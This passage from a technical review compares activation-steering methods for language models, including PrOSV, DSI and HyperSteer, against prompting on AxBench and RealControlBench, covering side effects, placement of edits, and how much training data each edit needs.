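Even the overall score can be higher for the method that is much less accurate. On these problems with Gemma-2-9B, the full-sequence vector has an overall score of 0.746 and an accuracy of 4.2%, while PrOSV has an overall score of 0.581 and an accuracy of 66.8%. The full-sequence vector scores higher overall because it adds much more of the concept, which outweighs its lower scores for fluency and relevance.

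### Steering in longer prompts

The word problems also test whether steering works in longer prompts, because each one follows five worked examples and the whole prompt averages about 1,000 tokens. Prompting had the highest overall score on all three models (1.03, 1.33 and 1.47). PrOSV scored lower than the full-sequence vector on the two Gemma models (0.39 vs. 0.70 and 0.58 vs. 0.75) but higher on Qwen (1.08 vs. 0.90).

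On the Gemma models, PrOSV mostly failed to add the concept, with concept scores of 0.358 and 0.608. This may be partly because the edited tokens' share of attention shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If a generated token gave equal attention to every prompt token, four edited tokens would receive 24% of that attention in a 17-token prompt and 0.4% in a 1,000-token prompt. This calculation is rough, because real attention is far from equal and tokens at the two ends can receive much more than their share. The explanation also doesn't account for Qwen's concept score of 1.023. Bao and colleagues attribute that score to Qwen's size and capability, but Qwen also comes from a different model family.

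The weak steering makes the ability scores on Gemma harder to interpret. PrOSV may have preserved more of the model's arithmetic partly because it had little effect on those prompts. The Qwen result is better evidence for the advantage of prompt-only edits, because PrOSV added almost as much of the concept there as the full-sequence vector did, with accuracy more than eleven times as high. Prompting still did better than both vectors on steering and accuracy.

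### Attention to the wrong tokens

Bao and colleagues suggest that full-sequence steering does harm by disturbing attention. They compared attention weights in Gemma-2-2B for one concept and one instruction, "How can I make a cake?". With the full-sequence vector, several attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention step) almost stopped attending to the words of the instruction and attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. With PrOSV, attention stayed close to the unedited model's. One instruction is weak evidence, but experiments on a different kind of edit support the idea.

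In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied steering vectors added to the queries. Adding a vector r with strength λ to a query changes its score for token j by λr·kⱼ/√m, where kⱼ is the token's key and m is the key dimension. An equal change for every token leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the vector can act only by moving attention from some tokens to others. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention away from these tokens, and stronger steering moved more.

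They then removed only the components of the vector that shifted attention from these important tokens to the rest. This reduced the loss of general ability to between a seventh and a fifth of its earlier size, while preserving over 95% of the steering effect. Misplaced attention therefore causes much of the damage when queries are edited. The same test isn't possible for an edit to the residual stream, which changes queries, keys, values and the MLP's input at once. Attention may be only one of several causes there.

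Experiments with mean-difference vectors suggest that text becomes corrupted at lower steering strengths when the vector is applied to the whole prompt. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the largest usable steering factor for four placements, each close to the strength at which corruption begins. For a Gemma model, the limit was 3 on all tokens, 5 on all prompt tokens, and 50 on either the last prompt token or the generated tokens alone. For a Llama model, the corresponding limits were 3, 5, 80 and 80.

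The limit for generated tokens alone is at least ten times the limit for the whole prompt, so much of the harm from full-sequence steering may come from changing how the model reads the user's request. Bao and colleagues instead blame excessive intervention during generation, but their placement experiment doesn't test this with a vector that acts only on generated tokens. The limits differ so much that a factor tuned for one placement can be useless at another, so a comparison of placements has to tune the factor for each.

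### Side effects of other edits

Yang and colleagues measured side effects for many of the methods in earlier sections, but not for PrOSV. They averaged eleven measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. On both Gemma-2 models, no hidden-state edit added more of the concept than prompting without also causing more side effects, not even the edits that beat prompting on AxBench's overall score.

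Trained edits generally caused fewer side effects than the mean difference and other untrained edits when the concept was expressed to the same degree. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training takes the output into account, whereas averaging hidden states does not directly constrain it. This is consistent with the idea that a mean difference carries unwanted features into the edit.

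They also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tasks, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. Some side effects must therefore depend on what the direction represents, because noise alone should have done similar harm in both directions. Steering at other tokens instead may not remove these effects.

### From mean differences to selected neurons

PrOSV changes which tokens the edit acts on. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, change which parts of the model it acts on. Their method, DSI, edits the outputs of attention heads before the layer adds them to the residual stream. In Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers with 24 heads each and 128 numbers per head make 86,016 numbers in total. Ernst and colleagues call each of these a neuron, and DSI edits at most n of them:

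1. Compute each neuron's mean difference between examples with and without the desired behaviour.
2. On examples without the behaviour, compute the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to each neuron. The gradient calculation treats some nonlinear steps as constants, which makes it less erratic.
3. Multiply each neuron's mean difference by its gradient. The product estimates how much adding the mean difference at that neuron would raise the correct answer's score. Keep the n neurons with the largest products and give each a scale s of 1.
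4. Adjust the scales to lower the loss on the correct answers, while keeping at most n of them above or below zero. Neurons can drop out and others can replace them.

The finished edit adds s times the mean difference to each selected neuron. Step 3 can rank a neuron that barely differs between the two sets of examples above one that differs more. For example, a neuron with a mean difference of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 has an estimated effect of 0.2. DSI ranks it below a neuron with a mean difference of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, which has an estimated effect of 0.5.

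Step 4 is necessary because neurons interact. Suppose the output is the product of two neurons that both have the value 1. Adding 1 to either neuron raises the output from 1 to 2, so the separately estimated gains sum to 2. But adding 1 to both raises the output to 2 × 2 = 4, a gain of 3. Neurons also interacted in the real models. In Llama, some of the 16 neurons with the best estimates for English-to-French translation even lowered the correct answer's score.

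Ernst and colleagues first tested DSI on 12 tasks with short answers. The table gives accuracy on the six tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. The models receive no examples or instructions that identify the task. The comparison method averages the outputs of a few influential attention heads and adds the result, called a function vector, to the residual stream at one layer.

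| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Function vector, best layer | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 64 neurons, mean differences with one shared scale | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 64 neurons, refined by DSI | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Thousands of neurons, mean differences with one shared scale | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Thousands of neurons, refined by DSI | 0.90 | 0.89 |

("Thousands" means as many neurons as the hidden state has entries, 3,072 in Llama and 4,096 in Qwen.)

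Refinement adds 0.23 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen when the edit uses 64 neurons, but only 0.06 and 0.09 when it uses thousands. Plain mean differences can therefore produce most of the effect on these tasks if the edit applies them to enough well-chosen neurons.

Ernst and colleagues found that DSI remained effective with 64 or more neurons when restricted to one layer a third of the way through the model. With fewer neurons, distributing them across layers gave much better accuracy.

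### DSI on AxBench

For AxBench, Ernst and colleagues refined the scales with the language-modelling loss on the 72 positive examples and applied the edit to every token except the first. On Gemma-2-2B and 9B, DSI performed about as well as recent trained steering vectors when it used as many neurons as the hidden state has entries (2,304 and 3,584). Reducing the number to 1,024 didn't lower the scores much. With 64 neurons, DSI scored lower but still did about as well as some older steering methods.

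DSI very probably does better than a mean difference in the residual stream, based on a rough comparison using scores for individual concepts. With 256 neurons on the 9B model, DSI scored above 0.75 on 150 text concepts, with an average of about 1.04 on those concepts. The set has about 334 text concepts, so the average over all of them must be at least 0.47, even if the rest scored zero. The mean difference scored 0.322 at the same site, but that figure also includes concepts about code and mathematics, which may be harder.

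Edits for different concepts share many of the same neurons. In the 9B model, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the 150 edits, and most of the selected neurons were in the later half of the model. Ernst and colleagues think the shared neurons help coordinate how the model expresses a concept. These neurons could also reflect something common to all the positive examples, such as the style of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them.

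### Is the mean difference or its placement the weak point?

DSI's results on the short-answer tasks partly support the idea that mean differences work well when they are added in the right place. Moving from a function vector to mean differences on thousands of selected neurons, with no refinement beyond one shared scale, raised accuracy from 0.57 to 0.84 in Llama and from 0.33 to 0.80 in Qwen. But a function vector isn't a mean difference, so this step changes more than the placement. The selection also uses gradients of the correct answer's score, which provide information that averaging alone doesn't.

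DSI's AxBench scores are evidence for a trained edit in a new place, but they don't show how well an untrained edit would do there, because Ernst and colleagues report the unrefined version only for the short-answer tasks. Refinement can change each scale freely, so the finished edit may point in a different direction from the mean difference, even on the selected neurons. The mean differences therefore serve mainly as a starting point and as a guide to how far each neuron normally moves.

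The PrOSV results also suggest that direction and placement can't be judged separately. For the same concept, the directions trained for four prompt tokens and for the full sequence had cosine similarities below 0.25, so a direction that suits one placement is probably poor for the other. Bao and colleagues didn't apply a mean-difference vector to the four tokens, but they tried a related method that adds averaged differences to the prompt's stored values. It scored 0.180 on ten concepts with Qwen2.5-32B. They used a strength recommended for other models without tuning it, so the method might do better, but moving an averaged edit into the prompt was clearly not enough by itself.

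In AxBench, ReFT-r1 controlled concepts far better than the mean difference did when both were applied in the same place, which still suggests that the averaged direction is itself a weakness. A better choice of neurons might close part of that gap, and running DSI on AxBench without step 4 would show how much.

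## Unseen concepts, other tasks and the amount of training data

A steering method can generalize in three ways: to new instructions for a concept it already has examples of, to concepts it has no examples of, and to other kinds of task, such as following a formatting rule or deciding when to use a tool. AxBench's main test covers only new instructions. In the experiments below, a trained network generated useful vectors for unseen concepts. On other tasks, mean-difference vectors mostly did much worse than prompting.

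An average score overstates how reliably steering works, even when only the instructions are new. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect of steering vectors on individual inputs for many behaviours. For every behaviour, the same vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and on some inputs it produced the opposite of the intended behaviour.

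### Writing a vector from a description

Averaging and per-concept training both need examples of the concept. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, avoid this by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the steering vector from a description. Training works like this:

1. The hypernetwork reads a description, such as "references to legal terminology". A small MLP turns its final hidden state into a vector of d numbers.
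2. The frozen Gemma model processes an instruction with this vector added to every token at layer 20.
3. Training lowers the usual loss on an answer that contains the concept by changing only the hypernetwork's weights.

The hypernetwork starts as a copy of Gemma, in some versions with the last layers removed. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 of AxBench's descriptions with 72 instructions each, roughly 1.15 million examples in total. They then tested it with new instructions on 500 concepts from training and 500 it had never seen.

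They built three versions. The first sees only the description, so it gives each concept one fixed vector. The second also reads the user's instruction as text. The third instead reads the steered model's own hidden states for that instruction, through extra attention layers. The table gives overall steering scores, with the baselines from AxBench:

| Method | 2B, unseen concepts | 2B, seen concepts | 9B, unseen concepts | 9B, seen concepts |
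|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| HyperSteer, with instruction text | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| HyperSteer, with hidden states | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.722 | – | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | – | 0.178 | – | 0.322 |

The description-only version can be compared most directly with ReFT-r1 and the mean difference, because all three apply the same edit at the same layer and tokens. On the 9B model, it scored 0.633 on unseen concepts. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 using 72 positive and 72 negative examples of each concept, and the mean difference scored only about half that with the same examples. On the 2B model, the description-only version scored lower than ReFT-r1 but twice as high as the mean difference. The two sets of concepts differ,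 but prompting scores about the same on both, so they are probably about equally hard.

Much of what makes a trained direction work therefore seems predictable from the concept's description. In a smaller experiment that supports this, Sun and colleagues trained the description-only version to reproduce ReFT-r1's vectors, without using the model's output. It scored 0.375 on ten unseen concepts, compared with 0.340 when trained with the language-modelling loss.

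Access to the hidden states adds 0.235 on the 2B model and 0.301 on the 9B model for unseen concepts. The edit is still a single vector for each instruction, but its direction can now change with the request. This input dependence is very different from LoReFT's, because the network that computes the vector has nearly as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B. Before the answer begins, it can presumably compute a direction that fits the concept to the request, such as legal terminology to a pasta recipe. A small edit couldn't do that, so the gain is weak evidence for making small edits depend on the input.

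HyperSteer is on par with prompting, as Sun and colleagues describe it, only for concepts from its training set. On unseen concepts, its best version reached 80% of prompting's score on the 2B model and 86% on the 9B model. That is still impressive compared with the later RePS vectors, which were each trained on examples of their own concept and scored 0.606 and 0.892 at the same two sites.

The hypernetwork needs many training concepts. Its score on unseen concepts rose by about the same amount each time the number of training concepts doubled, while the compute needed per concept fell. According to a fitted curve, training the hypernetwork starts to take less compute than training separate ReFT-r1 vectors at just under 300 concepts, at least for reaching the same loss on ten concepts from the training set.

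However, "unseen" is a fairly weak condition here. All the descriptions are labels for features of the same sparse autoencoders, and among 16,000 labels, an unseen one may closely resemble some seen in training. Missing examples are also easy to supply, since a language model can write them, as in AxBench. HyperSteer avoids both that step and the separate training run, but so does prompting.

In one of Sun and colleagues' side experiments, the hypernetwork scored higher when it was trained on answers by GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, than on answers by Gemma. They suspect either that Gemma's answers were worse or that the judge favours answers in its own style. If the judge does favour its own style, AxBench benefits every edit trained to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's answers. A mean difference would benefit less, because a style common to both sets of examples cancels out.

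### Rules about form

Users might want to do more than add a concept to a short answer. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering on instruction following, tool use, mathematical reasoning, reasoning length and recognising unsafe actions. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

The benchmark includes no low-rank trained edit such as LoReFT and no vector trained on the model's output, so its results apply to mean-difference vectors and related methods and leave open how learned edits would perform. Besides prompting, it tests the mean difference and two related methods that use a principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. These three methods use no gradient training. Three others do, but only to fit hidden states. One steers along the weights of a linear probe, another steers along a feature from a sparse autoencoder,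 and the third, inference-time intervention (ITI), trains probes to choose 48 attention heads and then shifts their outputs along mean differences.

For instruction following, Cai, Hu and colleagues took 100 questions and appended a rule, such as "Answer in lowercase". They recorded the hidden state just before the answer begins, with and without the rule, and averaged the differences. They then added the vector while the model answered 200 new questions that didn't mention the rule. An answer counts as a success if a program confirms that it obeys the rule and a language model judges it coherent and adequate. The table gives success rates in percent:

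| Rule | Qwen, prompting | Qwen, mean difference | Llama, prompting | Llama, mean difference | Gemma, prompting | Gemma, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 97.5 | 85 | 90 | 80.5 | 88.5 | 89 |
| One sentence | 94 | 67 | 93 | 28 | 86 | 13 |
| No commas | 95 | 29 | 91 | 20 | 92.5 | 59 |
| Ends with a question | 94 | 9 | 89 | 3.5 | 89 | 6 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 97.5 | 0 | 91.5 | 0 | 93.5 | 0 |

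Averaged over the rules, prompting succeeded 90–96% of the time, while steering with the mean difference succeeded 26–38% of the time. The true gap is probably a little wider, because the experimenters chose each rule's layer and strength on the same 200 questions they used for scoring. No other hidden-state edit did much better. Among these edits, the probe direction had the highest average on Qwen (39%) and Llama (28%).

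The pattern across rules makes sense for a fixed vector, which makes the same change at every token. That suits writing in lowercase, which is required throughout, better than ending with a particular sentence, which requires nothing until the end. On Qwen, steering towards a final question lowered the success rate from 16% without steering to 9%. But avoiding commas is also a constant requirement, and the vector did poorly there on two of the three models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

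The direction itself may also be wrong, because a direction that detects a rule doesn't necessarily make the model follow it. ITI's failure is consistent with this. In Qwen, at least 643 of the 1,152 attention heads detected each rule perfectly on 40 test examples, but shifting 48 of them left the average success rate at 3.2%, the same as without steering. Training on answers that obey the rule would address this problem directly, though a fixed trained vector would still apply the same push at every token.

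### Tool use and reasoning

In the agent tasks, a model receives a request and a list of tools. It should call a tool if it can, ask for clarification if the request leaves out a required detail, and decline to call anything if no tool fits. Cai, Hu and colleagues computed a vector for each of these actions from 2,700 pairs of responses to the same request.

They used three measures. Decision success requires the right action and an appropriate response, over 600 requests. For the 400 requests that need clarification or have no suitable tool, the user then supplies what was missing. Follow-up success requires both the right first decision and a correct call afterwards. The last measure covers 600 longer conversations in which the tools really run, and a conversation counts only if it passes every check. All figures are percentages:

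| Measure | Model | No steering | Prompting | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Qwen | 32.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Decision | Llama | 25.7 | 41.0 | 25.8 |
| Decision | Gemma | 38.7 | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| Follow-up | Qwen | 13.0 | 24.5 | 18.3 |
| Follow-up | Llama | 2.0 | 20.8 | 2.3 |
| Follow-up | Gemma | 20.5 | 45.3 | 25.3 |
| Whole conversation | Qwen | 8.3 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Whole conversation | Llama | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
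| Whole conversation | Gemma | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

On Qwen, the mean-difference vector matches prompting on the first decision but does worse once the user has replied. The vector still pushes the model towards asking questions on the second turn, whatever the reply. This push helps while a detail is missing but may get in the way when the model should call the tool. By contrast, a prompted model can interpret its instruction in light of the reply.

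The mean difference beats prompting on whole conversations for all three models, but only by three conversations out of 600 on Qwen, ten on Llama and one on Gemma, and neither method makes these models reliable agents.

Results on reasoning problems were mixed. The vector here was the average difference between correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and the model's own solutions to 160 competition problems. On 280 other problems from the same collection, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 81.4% to 83.9%, lowered Llama's from 48.6% to 46.1% and left Gemma's unchanged. On two harder contests, Qwen's accuracy stayed at 60% and 10%, while Llama solved only two more problems out of 40 and one more out of 30.

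Mean-difference vectors do better on some behaviours than these tasks suggest. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the outputs showed each one. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting, but 51.4 on public figures such as Marie Curie, where prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but can't easily supply knowledge about a person.

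That fits the rest of their results reasonably well, but the trait scores don't account for relevance or coherence, so an answer can score as extremely extraverted while ignoring the question. Across all behaviours, steering cut the average relevance of the answers to 44, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence to 49, compared with about 88. AxBench's harmonic mean would have penalised these drops heavily.

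### How many examples an edit needs

Learned edits have more parameters to fit than difference-of-means vectors, so one might expect them to need more data. *Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024), an early toy study, supports a version of this. It compared fixed vectors with more expressive edits that use projections, applying both to a small classifier. Krasheninnikov and Krueger made the task harder by packing features more densely, steering more attributes at once, and giving an attribute more possible values. Fixed vectors got worse as the task became harder, while the expressive edits did so only when data was scarce. With little data, though, fixed vectors usually performed better, however hard the task was.

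Steering an attribute with several values is hard with a fixed vector because setting every hidden state to a middle value means moving some up and others down. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* tested a low-rank edit that can do this because it depends linearly on the hidden state. In another toy classifier, the edit beat fixed vectors when steering required a complex transformation, but on easy tasks it needed more data than they did. Neither study tested a language model.

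Experiments on language models have mostly varied the amount of data for one kind of edit at a time. *TARDIS* (2025), which uses steering to adapt models to text from a different period, found 100–200 samples sufficient for averaged vectors. This agrees with the earlier finding that 150 pairs usually give a stable mean difference.

Bas and Novak found that with few examples, the behaviour was strongest at a low steering factor. Adding examples made the vector more effective and allowed higher factors to be used, even though the raw difference between the averages shrank.

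A shorter vector can be a better one because averaging over more pairs removes noise. Suppose each pair of examples differs by a true direction of length 1 plus random noise with an average squared length of 20. The mean over n pairs then has an average squared length of 1 + 20/n. With 5 pairs this is 5, and the cosine similarity with the true direction is about 0.45. With 100 pairs it is 1.2, and the similarity is about 0.91. The vector is less than half as long, almost entirely because it contains less noise. Noise may also explain why the size of the difference between the averages did not predict which of the 50 behaviours would steer well (the correlation was −0.05).

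Trained vectors can work with very little data. Bao and colleagues trained their prompt-only vector on 3 to 72 examples for ten concepts, at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. Scores rose with the number of examples, but reached 0.438 with only three. In AxBench, the mean difference scored 0.297 at the same layer with 144 examples. The comparison is loose, because AxBench used 500 concepts and steered every token. Still, the results suggest that a shortage of data is not a reason to prefer averaging, at least for concepts like these.

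Small samples are riskier for a direction trained only to classify hidden states. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that such training starts close to the mean difference. When all weights are zero, the classifier gives every example a probability of one half, so the first gradient step adds the positive states and subtracts the negative ones with equal weight. If the two sets are the same size, this gives the direction of the mean difference. Later steps give more weight to examples the classifier still gets wrong, so in a small sample a few unusual examples can pull the direction away from the mean difference.

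The closest thing to a comparison of averaged, trained and low-rank edits on equally little data comes from *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, which gave each method 200 examples per task. Its own method, JoLA, shifts and rescales the outputs of attention heads and learns which heads to edit. The contrast-based vector is a relative of the mean difference, and LoFIT trains fixed vectors for selected heads. The table gives accuracy in percent on commonsense questions and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge:

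| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B, commonsense | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 40.0 | 78.7 | 37.2 |
| Contrast-based vector | 63.6 | 35.5 | 69.9 | 29.2 |
| LoFIT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 69.9 | 43.1 |
| LoReFT | 66.0 | 40.9 | 72.7 | 47.7 |
| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 78.3 | 46.2 |
| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 82.4 | 51.6 |

LoReFT beat the contrast-based vector in all four columns, by 2 to 19 points. It also beat LoFIT's fixed vectors in all four, the opposite of what one would expect from the toy study when data is scarce. Perhaps 200 examples are enough to train a low-rank edit, or perhaps editing the residual stream suited these tasks better than editing the attention heads LoFIT selected.

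Each score is an average over five settings of a method, which lowers the scores of methods that are hard to tune, such as LoReFT. On the commonsense questions, Qwen did worse with LoReFT than with no edit. JoLA had the highest accuracy throughout, and on two of the commonsense datasets it was already ahead of the other methods with 100 training examples.
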